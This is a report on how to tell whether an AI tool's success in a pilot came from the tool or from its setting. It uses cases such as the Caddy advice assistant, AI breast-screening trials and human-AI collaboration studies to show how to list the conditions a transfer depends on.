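# Did the AI tool succeed, or did its setting? How to tell before using the tool elsewhere

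## What it means to credit the tool or the setting

When a trial of an AI tool goes well, the result depends partly on the tool and partly on the place that tried it. The staff may have been unusually skilled, the records unusually clean, or the answers easy to check. Someone who wants to take the tool from this first place (the source setting) to another hospital, company or group of users (the target setting) has to judge which of those conditions will also be present there. Researchers in medicine, social policy and, more recently, AI evaluation have studied this problem, usually calling it external validity.

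One example is Caddy, an AI assistant for people who give advice to the public. Citizens Advice Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford, a local branch of the British advice charity, built the first version, and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a UK government team, helped develop it for wider use. An adviser types in a client's question. Caddy searches the government website GOV.UK and the charity's own knowledge base, both trusted sources, and drafts an answer with links. A supervisor reads the draft, edits it if needed, and approves or rejects it. The adviser passes on only approved answers. According to Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, in a pilot of four to six weeks at six local offices, supervisors approved 80% of the drafts and the response time fell from ten minutes to four.

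Those supervisors could have answered the questions themselves, as they had done as part of their job before Caddy, when trainees sent them difficult cases by chat. Someone who could recognize a wrong draft therefore saw it before the client did. If a helpline without such a person installed the same software, the one draft in five that supervisors did not approve would go straight to the caller.

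### Conditions that travel and conditions that stay behind

This report uses two labels for the conditions a success depended on, neither of them an established term in the literature. A *system-given condition* is one that the AI product supplies wherever someone installs it, such as the model's ability or a built-in check. A *domain-given condition* is one that the setting supplied, such as expert users, clean records or an easy way to check results, and it does not move with the tool. Many domain-given conditions are what the philosopher Nancy Cartwright calls support factors, which must be present for an intervention to produce its effect.

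In Caddy's case, the language model, the search and the review screen are system-given, while the supervisor is domain-given. The phrase "human in the loop", common in descriptions of such tools, combines the two, but a vendor that supplies the review screen still leaves the buyer to find the supervisor. Having a supervisor on the rota does not guarantee meaningful review. Macleod and Austin argue in *Seeing the System*, from their own analysis of Caddy, that review means little unless the reviewer can see the sources and their dates, understands the system's limits and has the power to reject an answer.

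A three-month experiment at England's Department for Education produced a longer list. A central team of policy experts there spends much of its time answering questions from generalists in the regions, and the digital agency dxw worked with the department on two assistants that searched the guidance. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026) offers five conditions for anyone considering something similar to check: the documentation answers the questions that come in, there is a lot of it, it covers one subject, the questions take some time to answer, and the users know the subject and feel reasonably confident with AI. All five concern the workplace. The last is included partly because users have to recognise inaccurate answers. The assistants could not handle questions that depended on local circumstances, but they helped the expert who knew those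 circumstances find the national guidance that applied.

No expert checks the answers from GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's chatbot for the public, before users read them. Its developers did much of their checking beforehand, scoring 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand in the web pilot, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). The chatbot also points users to the original guidance. But *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026), from Think Digital Partners, relays a complaint from Dan Neidle, a tax expert, that it gave misleading answers to some tax questions. Most people who ask a chatbot about tax do so because they don't know the rule, so they would struggle to notice a misleading answer. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) found that when people took a test with an AI assistant,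 experts were more likely to recognise and ignore its false answers, while non-experts often did not.

### Success rates and effects

Caddy's 80% is a success rate, the share of cases that turned out well with the tool in use. A buyer needs to know the *effect of the tool*, which is the outcome with the tool minus the outcome the same people would have had without it. Nobody can observe the same adviser handling the same call both with and without the tool, so evaluators compare groups. In a randomized trial, they randomly choose who gets the tool.

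The government's project page, *Caddy*, reports comparisons of this kind from a randomized trial. Advisers with access to Caddy were twice as likely as the others to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's issue. The advisers themselves judged whether they had resolved it, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*. These two figures are effects of having access, but the 80% is not, because advisers in the control group had no Caddy drafts for anyone to approve. A ratio alone also doesn't show how large the gain was, since "1.5 times as likely" could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 50% to 75%.

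The setting includes what people would do without the tool. The UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* tells evaluators to describe the comparison group clearly, because otherwise nobody can interpret the result. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) describes how the Caddy team had to decide whether to use an expert or an average worker as the baseline. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a predictive model, such as sorting cases by hand-written rules. A tool that performs identically in two offices can have a large effect in one and none in the other if the second office was already doing well.

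### What a randomized trial settles

*Internal validity* is whether the tool caused the difference seen in the study. *External validity* is whether the effect holds for other people, settings, versions of the tool and outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes both ideas from the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell. Usage varies a little; for example, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) extends internal validity to interpretations that make no causal claim.

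Random assignment supports internal validity because, with enough participants, it makes the two groups alike on average in everything except access to the tool, even in things nobody thought to measure. People in the control group can spoil the comparison if they get access to the tool. The i.AI team has seen them borrow laptops from colleagues who had it, which tends to shrink the measured difference. But even a flawless trial tests the tool only under the conditions of one setting. In the design that Caddy's makers tested, every draft went to a supervisor, so comparing the groups can't show what happens when drafts go out unreviewed.

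*Randomised trials in context* explains Cartwright's view that a successful trial is good evidence that the treatment helped some of the people who took part, but that a claim about people elsewhere needs its own evidence. That evidence is also of a different kind. Rothwell (2006), in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, notes that one can mostly work out the requirements of internal validity from first principles, whereas judging external validity takes clinical expertise and detailed knowledge of routine care.

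*When randomization is not enough* (Omerovic, Råmunddal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty by comparing two recent trials of beta-blockers, heart drugs that doctors prescribe after a heart attack. The trial in Spain and Italy, with 8,505 patients, found no significant reduction in deaths or major cardiovascular events. The trial in Norway and Denmark, with 5,574 patients, found a rate of bad outcomes about 15% lower with the drug, mostly through fewer non-fatal heart attacks. Omerovic and colleagues suggest that genes, the intensity of follow-up care or even long Nordic winters might explain the difference, but they say they are speculating. The trials also used different beta-blockers and counted different outcomes, and their confidence intervals overlap, so chance may account for much of the gap. The comparison is weak evidence that the treatment works better in the north,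 but it is a fair warning against taking either trial alone as the answer for every country.

### One tool, two groups of users

Suppose novices succeed at a task 20% of the time without AI and 25% with it, while experts succeed 50% of the time without it and 80% with it.

| | Without AI | With AI | Effect of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| Experts | 50% | 80% | 30 points |

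A vendor runs a pilot with experts only and reports 80%. A manager whose staff are all novices reads the report, expects 80%, and gets 25%. A more careful manager asks about a control group and learns, correctly, that the tool raised the experts' result by 30 points. A good randomized trial among experts would produce the same figure, but adding it to the 20% that novices achieve without the tool gives a forecast of 50%, twice what they will achieve with it.

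The difference between the two effects, 30 minus 5, is the *interaction*, the amount by which the tool's effect changes when another condition, here expertise, changes. So 25 of the pilot's 30 points appear only with experts. Evaluators could not learn this from the pilot's data alone, because the pilot included no novices. With separate figures for each group, an evaluator could weight them by the mix of users in the target setting, which is the idea behind the transport formula in statistics.

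Experts don't necessarily gain more from an AI tool than novices do. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) examined tutoring decisions and found that novices followed the AI's suggestions more readily, while experts sometimes turned down good advice. Following the suggestions misled novices when the AI was wrong but raised their accuracy overall. When a tool is usually right, novices can therefore gain more than experts, and a pilot with only experts would then understate novices' gains.

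### Why the tool has no fixed share of the credit

Novices without AI succeed 20% of the time, and experts with AI succeed 80% of the time. The tool's share of this 60-point gap depends on whether the tool or expertise is added first. If novices get the tool first, their success rate rises by 5 points, and becoming experts then adds 55. If they become experts first, their success rate rises by 30 points, and the tool then adds the other 30. Both calculations are correct, so the tool's share can be 5 points (a twelfth of the gap) or 30 points (half of it). The 25-point difference is the interaction between the tool and expertise, which is counted toward whichever is added second.

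Epidemiologists face the same problem when they divide up a disease among its causes. Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, work with a quantity that makes the order explicit. For a risk factor *j*, and a set *S* of other factors already absent, it is

SAF(*j* | *S*) = [P(disease without *S*) − P(disease without *S* and *j*)] / P(disease)

It is the further drop in disease from removing *j*, as a proportion of all the initial disease. The order of removal can change each factor's value but not the sum over all the factors.

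Ignoring order altogether causes a different problem, because the separate credits can add up to more than the total. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* cites estimates of the share of oesophageal cancer deaths due to each cause, considered separately: smoking 39.1%, alcohol 31.8%, a diet low in fruit 19.0%, high body mass index 18.6% and chewing tobacco 7.3%. These add up to 115.8%. In our example, removing only the tool lowers success by 30 points, and removing only the expertise lowers it by 55. That gives 85 points of credit for a gap of 60, because the sum counts the 25 points of interaction twice.

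One convention is to average over every possible order, which would give the tool 17.5 points and expertise 42.5. Ferguson and colleagues do this for ten risk factors for stroke, sampling the orders at random because there are more than three million. Such an average might be a reasonable way to split a bonus, but it is useless as a forecast because no user in the example gains 17.5 points from the tool. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* observes that people who partition causes this way are summarising what they know, without considering an intervention. The manager, however, is deciding whether to install this tool for these staff.

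The manager can find out which conditions the effect depends on and whether the target setting has them. Here, most of the gain depends on having experts. Knowing that, the manager can hire some, pay for expert review, or decide not to use the tool, without knowing what percentage of the credit belongs to the tool.

### When a condition changes category

Product changes can move a condition from one category to the other. Caddy's makers first required a supervisor to review every response. Stanford Justice Innovation reports that during the pilot some advisers asked to approve low-risk answers themselves, and that the team planned a bank of vetted answers for use without a supervisor. In SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025), a record of a question-and-answer session with Scottish charities, Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice called the supervisor a crucial safeguard but expected to automate responses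 that proved consistently correct. A later government page, *Building better frontline services*, reports that more than 40 offices were using Caddy, more than 70 were waiting for it, and the tool was sending responses for human checks "when needed".

A bank of vetted answers and a rule for deciding which drafts need a human are both system-given, because every office that installs the product gets them. The human who receives those drafts is still domain-given. Changes like these make the tool easier to use elsewhere, but they also make it a different tool. Supervisors in the pilot saw every draft and approved 80%, which is no evidence that an automatic rule would pick out the other 20%.

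Something similar happened on a smaller scale at the Department for Education. The first assistant wrote in an authoritative voice that suited the experts, who could reword its answers more plainly for the generalists. dxw then built a version that used different voices for different parts of an answer, so the product did some of that rewording.

Whether something counts as part of the tool or the setting also depends on where the tool will be used next. Any Citizens Advice office that uses Caddy also gets the charity's knowledge base, so within that network the knowledge base is effectively part of the tool. But UKAuthority reported that i.AI also planned pilots in government departments. A department using Caddy to answer questions about its own rules would have to supply its own documents, however well or poorly it maintains them.

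## Listing the conditions the success depended on

Before testing anything, a buyer can list what the original success depended on, who supplied each item, and whether the new site has it. Making the list takes little effort, and it sometimes reveals a missing condition that would make a pilot pointless. The method comes mostly from education and social policy, where people were moving programmes between sites, with mixed results, long before AI tools were on the market.

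### "It worked there", "it works" and "it will work here"

Joyce and Cartwright's *Bridging the Gap Between Research and Practice* separates three claims that people often confuse when they discuss a trial. "It worked there" is a claim about the people in the study, and a good randomized trial can support it. "It works" is a general claim, covering most places and most ways of using the intervention. "It will work here" is a prediction about one site, which is what a head teacher or hospital manager needs.

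People usually infer the general claim from the trial, then the prediction from the general claim. That is reasonable for aspirin, which relieves headaches reliably in all sorts of people and places. Joyce and Cartwright doubt that many teaching programmes are so stable. They criticise the What Works Clearinghouse, an American service that rates education research, over a reading programme called Read 180. The Clearinghouse averaged six studies and told schools that an average pupil could expect to rise about six percentile points. But those studies support a forecast for another school only if it resembles the schools studied in the ways that made the programme work, and an average doesn't show what those ways were.

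They would rather have schools predict the local result directly, using three kinds of fact. The first is whether the intervention can lead to the outcome at that site at all. Rewarding parents for vaccinating their children achieves nothing where no clinic is within reach. The second is whether the site has the support factors the intervention needs. Educational software, for example, needs computers and pupils who can use them. The third is whether the site has any derailers, their term for things that stop the process partway. Long journeys home can derail a programme that relies on homework. Even a school's strengths can be derailers. A programme in which pupils mostly work alone may be a poor fit for a school whose pupils work well together.

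### Class sizes in Tennessee and California

Reducing class sizes in schools is the standard example of a success that was not repeated elsewhere. Starting in 1985, the STAR experiment in Tennessee randomly assigned pupils and teachers in 79 schools to small classes of 13 to 17 or ordinary ones of 22 to 25, from kindergarten to third grade (roughly ages five to nine). According to von Hippel and Wagner's *Does a successful randomized experiment lead to successful policy?*, the small classes raised reading and maths scores by 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations, with somewhat larger gains for poor and African American children. A gain of 0.20 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

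In July 1996, California's legislators, who had studied the Tennessee results, offered schools $650 for every pupil in those grades who was in a class of 20 or fewer. The state's classes averaged 29 pupils, and most schools reopened six weeks later. *What We Have Learned About Class Size Reduction in California* (Bohrnstedt and Stecher, 2002), the official evaluation, reports that schools needed about 18,000 more classrooms and took over libraries, laboratories and rooms meant for special education. The number of teachers in the early grades grew by 46% in three years, and the share without full credentials rose from 1.8% to 12.5% in two years.

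Tennessee's experiment had needed far fewer extra teachers. Random assignment also gave its small and ordinary classes equally good teachers on average, so comparing them couldn't show how much the gain depended on good teachers. A support factor is easy to miss when both groups share it.

Researchers disagree about whether California's class-size programme raised test scores. Bohrnstedt and Stecher call the evidence inconclusive. Third-graders in small classes scored slightly higher in 1998, but later score increases across the state did not match differences in how many years students had spent in small classes, and by 2001 hardly any large classes remained for comparison. Von Hippel and Wagner say the programme produced no gain. They cite an estimate by Jepsen and Rivkin that smaller classes raised scores by 0.1 standard deviations, but that the influx of new and underqualified teachers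 cancelled the benefit.

Thompson (2009), in *How to tell when efficacy will NOT translate into effectiveness*, also blames teacher quality, and distinguishes obstacles that exist before a programme arrives from those its rollout creates. Thompson argues that planners should find the second kind easier to foresee. For example, smaller classes need more teachers, and if qualified teachers are scarce, schools will hire unqualified ones. A hospital could make a similar mistake with an AI alert system that did well on one ward because a specialist nurse answered every alert. If the hospital switched it on in all twenty wards, the nurse would get more alerts than they could answer.

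Teacher quality may not be the whole explanation. Florida cut its class sizes after 2002, to 18 in the earliest grades, and von Hippel and Wagner report that scores did not rise there either, apparently for some reason other than inexperienced teachers. They also point out that neither state cut as deeply as Tennessee. California's classes did end up larger, at 20 rather than 15, but its cut was just as big in proportion. A formula that the researcher Gene Glass fitted to earlier class-size experiments depends only on that proportion:

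expected gain = β × ln(size of large class / size of small class)

The gain is in standard deviations, and β was about 0.45 in the longer randomized studies. Cutting classes from 22.5 pupils to 15 gives an expected gain of 0.18. California's cut from 30 to 20 gives the same expected gain, because the ratio is also 1.5. If the formula holds for classes of that size, the size of the cut does not explain California's disappointing results.

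Tennessee failed to repeat STAR's success. After the experiment, the state gave its 17 poorest districts money to cut early-grade classes to 15 students. Von Hippel and Wagner found no evidence that test scores rose, and the districts seem not to have hired more teachers or made classes smaller. If so, a missing support factor isn't needed to explain the result. A list of conditions should therefore start with whether the target site will get what the source site had, which for software includes whether the staff will open it.

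### Drawing up the list for an AI tool

An evaluator can list the conditions by tracing the steps from installing the tool to the outcome and asking what had to be true for each step to lead to the next. With Caddy, the advice assistant, an adviser has to type in the relevant facts, the search has to find the right page, the supervisor has to notice if the draft is wrong, and the client has to act on the answer. A condition is system-given if it would be present even if the vendor shipped only the product. Otherwise it is domain-given, and somebody has to find out whether the target site has it.

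The tool's daily users are a better source for this list than the project's final report. Joyce and Cartwright describe a study by Datnow and Castellano of Success for All, a reading programme that had done well in trials. Nearly all the teachers had adapted it to suit their pupils or to make up for what they saw as its faults. Users of an AI tool may also adapt it or work around its faults without telling the vendor.

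Users' knowledge belongs on almost every list, because users frame the request, supply facts that the tool can't see, and spot errors in the answer. An accountant who asks a chatbot about the sale of a client's house knows to mention that the client lived abroad for part of the time they owned it, which the client might not think to do. Experiments can measure these contributions separately, but the list only has to record what users in the source setting knew.

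The quality of the input data matters too. Yu and Talwalkar (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, reviewed ten papers on why organisations adopt AI, and problems with data quality or availability came up in all ten. Data quality depends partly on recording habits. Two hospitals can use the same record system but differ in what their staff write down and how soon, so a model that reads the records will receive different information about similar patients.

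Even good inputs can differ from the ones a developer tested. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on a Google system that reads mammograms. Researchers first tried it on 115,973 past mammograms from five services in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without affecting anyone's care. The new data differed enough that the score above which the system flags a scan needed resetting.

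A pilot may also get help that later sites won't, such as vendor engineers who answer the phone at once or a keen doctor who trains everyone on the ward. Joyce and Cartwright warn that training and supporting teachers can change the results of education trials, as can knowing who is getting the new programme. A buyer can ask how many hours the vendor and keen local staff put into the pilot, and who would put in those hours at the new site.

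### Why coding is an unusual place to succeed

When an output is easy to check, the user needs less expertise to catch mistakes. Code is unusually easy to check, because a programmer can run it and its tests and see at once whether they pass. *Coding Agents Are Outliers*, an essay about AI systems that write software, argues that their success is a misleading template for other work. Programmers have also documented their working routines online, including code reviews and accounts of what went wrong, so models can learn the routines as well as the code. And the people who build the models use them to write software, so they encounter the models' faults themselves. In marketing, by contrast, results may take months to appear, and the quality of legal advice may become clear only when a case ends years later.

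*Utility Barriers for AI Assistance in Knowledge Work* compares coding with law in more detail. If a coding tool makes something up, the code fails to compile or a test fails, and the tool can try again, but a lawyer who cites a precedent made up by a legal tool may be fined. The legal tool would need a mock trial or a call to a judge to get feedback as good as a programmer's.

Both essays argue from experience, without measurements, and they draw the contrast too sharply. A legal tool can check whether a case exists, even if it can't check whether a judge will be persuaded. Tests catch only the faults that somebody wrote tests for. A coding tool can run tests, but the tests often come from the customer. An assistant that did well at a software company with thorough tests may do much worse at one with hardly any, even though both companies would call the work coding.

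### What the tool replaced

In studies of breast screening, a reader can easily overlook what the AI tool replaced. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Of the cancers found either at screening or before the next round, screening found 80.5% with AI (95% confidence interval 76.4% to 84.2%) and 73.8% without it (68.9% to 78.3%). False alarms were equally rare in both groups.

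Without AI, two breast radiologists read every scan. In the AI-supported group, the software marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. About 90% of scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. So the trial mostly compared one radiologist with AI against two without it. It had no group in which a single radiologist worked without AI.

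In many countries, one radiologist normally reads each scan, and a clinic there could not expect the same benefits. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the method cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. Rough arithmetic shows where the saving came from. Two radiologists reading 100 scans make 200 readings. Under the AI rule, 90 scans get one reading and ten get two, which makes 110. A clinic with a single reader starts at 100, so the same rule would increase its work by 10% and require a second radiologist. If the clinic leaves out the second readings, it still saves no work, and it is no longer using the method that the trial tested.

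The effect on detection is harder to guess. A radiologist working alone probably misses more cancers than a pair would, which leaves more for the AI to find. But the Swedish result includes second opinions on the riskiest scans, which the clinic would not have. The difference of 6.7 percentage points therefore can't be used to predict the effect at a clinic like this.

South Korea's screening programme provides closer evidence. Chang, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)*, studied 24,543 women whose scans were each read by one breast specialist, first without AI and then with it. The specialists found 123 cancers without AI and 140 with it, and recalled hardly any more women for further checks. Some of the gain may come from reading each scan twice, and radiologists who know they will see the AI's result may read less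 carefully the first time.

Chang and colleagues also ran a simulation in which general radiologists found 95 cancers without AI and 120 with it. That was almost as many as the specialists had found unaided, but the general radiologists recalled 1,690 women, compared with 1,100 for the unaided specialists. A clinic staffed by generalists might gain more from the AI than one staffed by specialists, if it has time for the extra scans and biopsies.

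In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, two German radiologists read each scan, with or without the AI. They could choose whether to use it, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

| Country | Reading without AI | Reading with AI | Cancers found per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Two radiologists | One for about 90% of scans, two for the rest | 5.0 without, 6.4 with |
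| Germany | Two radiologists | Two radiologists, AI optional | 5.7 without, 6.7 with |
| South Korea | One specialist | The same specialist, reading again | 5.0 without, 5.7 with |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, pools the Swedish and Korean studies with a third in which AI replaced one of two radiologists. The pooled estimate is a 13% rise in detection, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 55% rise. The reviewers advise against using this estimate because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

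### The list filled in for one clinic

Kristina Lång, who led the Swedish trial, told Lund University that getting started is fairly easy, since in principle a clinic only has to connect the software to its existing systems. That may be true of a Swedish clinic that already employs two readers. The table below applies the Swedish result to an imaginary clinic where one general radiologist reads every scan and a nearby hospital sees recalled women.

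| Condition | Who supplies it | Evidence that it mattered | Present in the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores and marks | Vendor | The trial tested them together with the new reading rule, not separately | Yes |
| A threshold that suits the local scans | Vendor and clinic | A different system needed its threshold reset in the NHS | Unknown |
| Breast specialists as readers | Clinic | In the Korean simulation, generalists gained more cancers but recalled more women | No |
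| A second radiologist for the highest scores | Clinic | Part of the method, but the trial did not vary it | No |
| Follow-up for recalled women | Hospital | No direct test, though a cancer cannot be confirmed without it | Yes, but perhaps not for many more women |
| Two readers per scan beforehand | National programme | The saving in work depends on it arithmetically | No |

The clinic could fix some of this by paying a radiologist elsewhere to give second opinions on the highest scores and asking the hospital how many more women it could see. It can't save a second reading that it never had, so the manager should remove the 44% from the business case. The threshold is hard to sort because it comes preset with the product, but the right value depends on the clinic's scans. Conditions like this should stay on the list until someone has checked them locally.

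### Ready-made checklists and their limits

Researchers who study how organisations take up new practices have their own checklists. The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR), which Laura Damschroder and colleagues published in 2009 and later revised, sorts several dozen factors under five headings: the innovation, external factors such as funding and regulation, the organisation, the individuals involved, and the process of introducing the change. NASSS (nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability), which Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues published in 2017 for health technologies, has seven headings, including the illness, the technology, its value and the organisation. The assessor judges each to be simple, complicated or complex, and projects that are complex under several headings tend to fail. CFIR is better for finding specific factors that a buyer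 has forgotten, and NASSS is better for judging whether the whole project is too ambitious.

Yu and Talwalkar offer a shorter sheet for AI, drawn from 16 interviews in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. It covers the user's background, their view of the model, the consequences for them (such as legal liability) and the effects on other people. They leave testing the sheet to future work.

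These tools mainly address whether people will adopt something and keep using it, not whether it will do any good. California's class-size programme was widely adopted. Within four years nearly every early class in the state was small, and in 2002 none of the 38 districts that Bohrnstedt and Stecher surveyed was thinking of dropping the programme soon. Yet the evidence on achievement was still inconclusive. Someone working through CFIR would probably have noticed the shortage of teachers, since the framework covers resources, but might have treated it as an obstacle to getting the programme running. The programme went ahead despite the shortage, which may have cancelled the benefit. Joyce and Cartwright similarly complain that implementation research mostly helps people carry out a programme and does less to help them predict its results.

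The buyer's own list has weaknesses too. Any two sites differ in hundreds of ways, so a sceptic can always find a missing condition, which an enthusiast can then call minor. The list doesn't show how much each condition mattered, and it can omit the most important one if everybody in the source setting took it for granted. A plausible story about a condition, such as the one about California's teachers, is weak evidence that it mattered. The evidence is better where somebody has varied the condition and measured the result. Chang and colleagues did this, though only in a simulation, when they compared specialists with general radiologists.

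## Separating the user's knowledge from the tool's contribution

Two experimental designs can show how much of a success depended on what the users knew. One compares what people achieve alone, what the AI achieves alone, and what they achieve together. In the other, researchers randomly give the tool to some experts and some novices, then check which group gains more from it.

### The person alone, the AI alone and the two together

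*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. Participants saw a case and the software's prediction, then made the final decision. The software was equally accurate in two of the tasks, but the results were very different.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
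| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues call it augmentation when a person using the AI does better than the person alone, and synergy when the pair also does better than the AI alone. The software helped people with hotel reviews but would have scored higher without them, so that result was augmentation only. There was synergy with birds, where the pair did better than either the person or the software alone.

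On birds, the software alone scored 73%. Working with people who could already identify most of the birds raised that to 90%, so a buyer who saw only the higher figure might give the software too much credit. People who can't tell a finch from a sparrow would probably add much less.

| Result | What it suggests for a new site |
|---|---|
| The pair beats both the person and the AI | Both contributed, so expect less from users who know less |
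| The pair matches the AI and beats the person | The AI did nearly all the work, so the result should mostly travel if the new site can supply similar inputs |
| The pair beats the person but not the AI | Users overruled some right answers, and users elsewhere may overrule more or fewer |
| The pair does no better than the person | The AI's ability did not reach the users, so its own score predicts little |

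The comparison is often easy to make. With Caddy, for example, an evaluator could score the drafts before supervisors edited them. But the label "AI alone" can be misleading, because somebody always chooses what to give the software. If an expert writes the request, the AI's score partly reflects the expert's knowledge.

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, comparing people working with an AI to the person and the AI each working alone. On average, the pairs beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better, the person or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The pairs scored 0.46 above the person alone when the person was the better of the two, but 0.54 below the AI alone when the AI was better. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues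 suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the software.

These averages are now mainly of historical interest. Many people today use AI to create things, but only about 10% of the results came from tasks of that kind, while about 85% came from tasks where people chose from fixed options. The models were also much weaker than today's. A buyer can't assume that either the person or the AI will be better, but can find out which is better at a particular task.

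### Catching each other's mistakes

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out the conditions for synergy in yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has a disease. Each case has a first judgement by the person, a judgement by the AI, and a final decision. Suppose that when the first two agree, the final decision is the same. Then only the disagreements can make the pair better or worse, and the definitions give:

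gain over the AI = P(person right, AI wrong, final right) − P(person wrong, AI right, final wrong)

gain over the person = P(person wrong, AI right, final right) − P(person right, AI wrong, final wrong)

Synergy requires the user and the AI together to do better than either does alone. For that, the user has to correct the AI's mistakes more often than they reject its right answers, and accept its corrections more often than its mistakes mislead them.

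The hotel and bird figures illustrate this if we assume that the person's mistakes and the software's are unrelated. In 100 hotel reviews, the two would disagree on 48. Always siding with the software would be right on 33 of those, but the participants' overall score implies that they got 29 right. In 100 bird pictures, the two would disagree on 36. Participants who always trusted themselves would get 22 of those right, but their overall score implies 31, so they seem to have known when to defer to the software.

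People and software often find the same cases hard, so each catches fewer of the other's mistakes. Campagner and colleagues found in seven clinical case studies that synergy could survive even when doctors relied too heavily on the AI, provided the two made different mistakes. They also found a "dominance trap", in which an AI that was much more accurate than the people could discourage them from correcting it, so the pair did no better than the AI alone.

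Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, approach the problem through information. Let *v*(*H*) be the most that the human's own information could reduce the expected cost of errors, and *v*(*A*, *H*) the most that the AI's and the human's information could reduce it together. The value that the AI adds for this user is then

*v*(*A* | *H*) = *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*H*)

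The actual benefit is this amount minus a penalty for using the AI's advice badly. If the penalty is larger than the amount, the user would do better without the tool.

One way to incur the penalty is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, then sees a blood test result that multiplies the odds of disease by four. The probability should rise to 80%. If an AI reaches the same conclusion from the same test, the probability should stay at 80%. A doctor who treats the AI as an independent second opinion multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 94%.

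A nurse who hadn't seen the blood test would learn something from the same AI message. So a tool can be less useful to people who already have the information it provides, and more useful to people who know enough to check its output.

### Crossing access to the tool with expertise

In the meta-analysis, the type of participant made no significant difference to synergy. That is weak evidence that expertise doesn't matter, because the doctors, students and paid online workers in those experiments did different tasks with different software. A better test gives experts and novices the same tasks and randomly decides, within each group, who gets the tool. An evaluator can then fit this equation:

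expected outcome = *a* + *b* × tool + *c* × expert + *d* × tool × expert

"Tool" is 1 for people with access and 0 for the others, and "expert" is 1 for experts and 0 for novices. The tool's effect is *b* for novices and *b* + *d* for experts, so *d* is the interaction. In the earlier example of novices and experts, *b* was 5 points and *d* was 25.

A clearly positive *d* means that experts gained more, so a site with only novices should expect a smaller gain than the pilot's average. If *d* is close to zero, the tool's effect in one group may also hold for the other, even though experts still get better results. If *d* is negative, novices gained more, probably because the tool supplied something that experts already had. The manager of a novice team should also check *b* itself, which could be negative.

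With equal numbers in all four groups, the standard error of the interaction, *d*, is twice that of the tool's average effect, so measuring *d* as precisely takes four times as many people. A trial that finds "no significant interaction" may have been too small to detect one.

Random assignment also covers only access to the tool, because an evaluator can't assign existing expertise at random. If the experts in a trial were also more motivated or had better equipment, *d* includes the effects of those differences. It still helps predict what similar people would gain, but it doesn't show that training novices would give them the experts' results. To find that out, an evaluator would have to randomise the training.

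### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill in everyday life, such as a student who develops a severe headache at the cinema. The 1,298 participants, all UK adults, had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of this last group, the control group, used internet searches or their own knowledge.

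When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models managed less than 34.5% and less than 44.2%, respectively. They chose the right course of action about as often as the control group but were significantly worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the people using the models named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group did.

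The transcripts show where users lost the benefit of the models' ability. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, so in nearly a third of them the user had no right answer to choose. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those.

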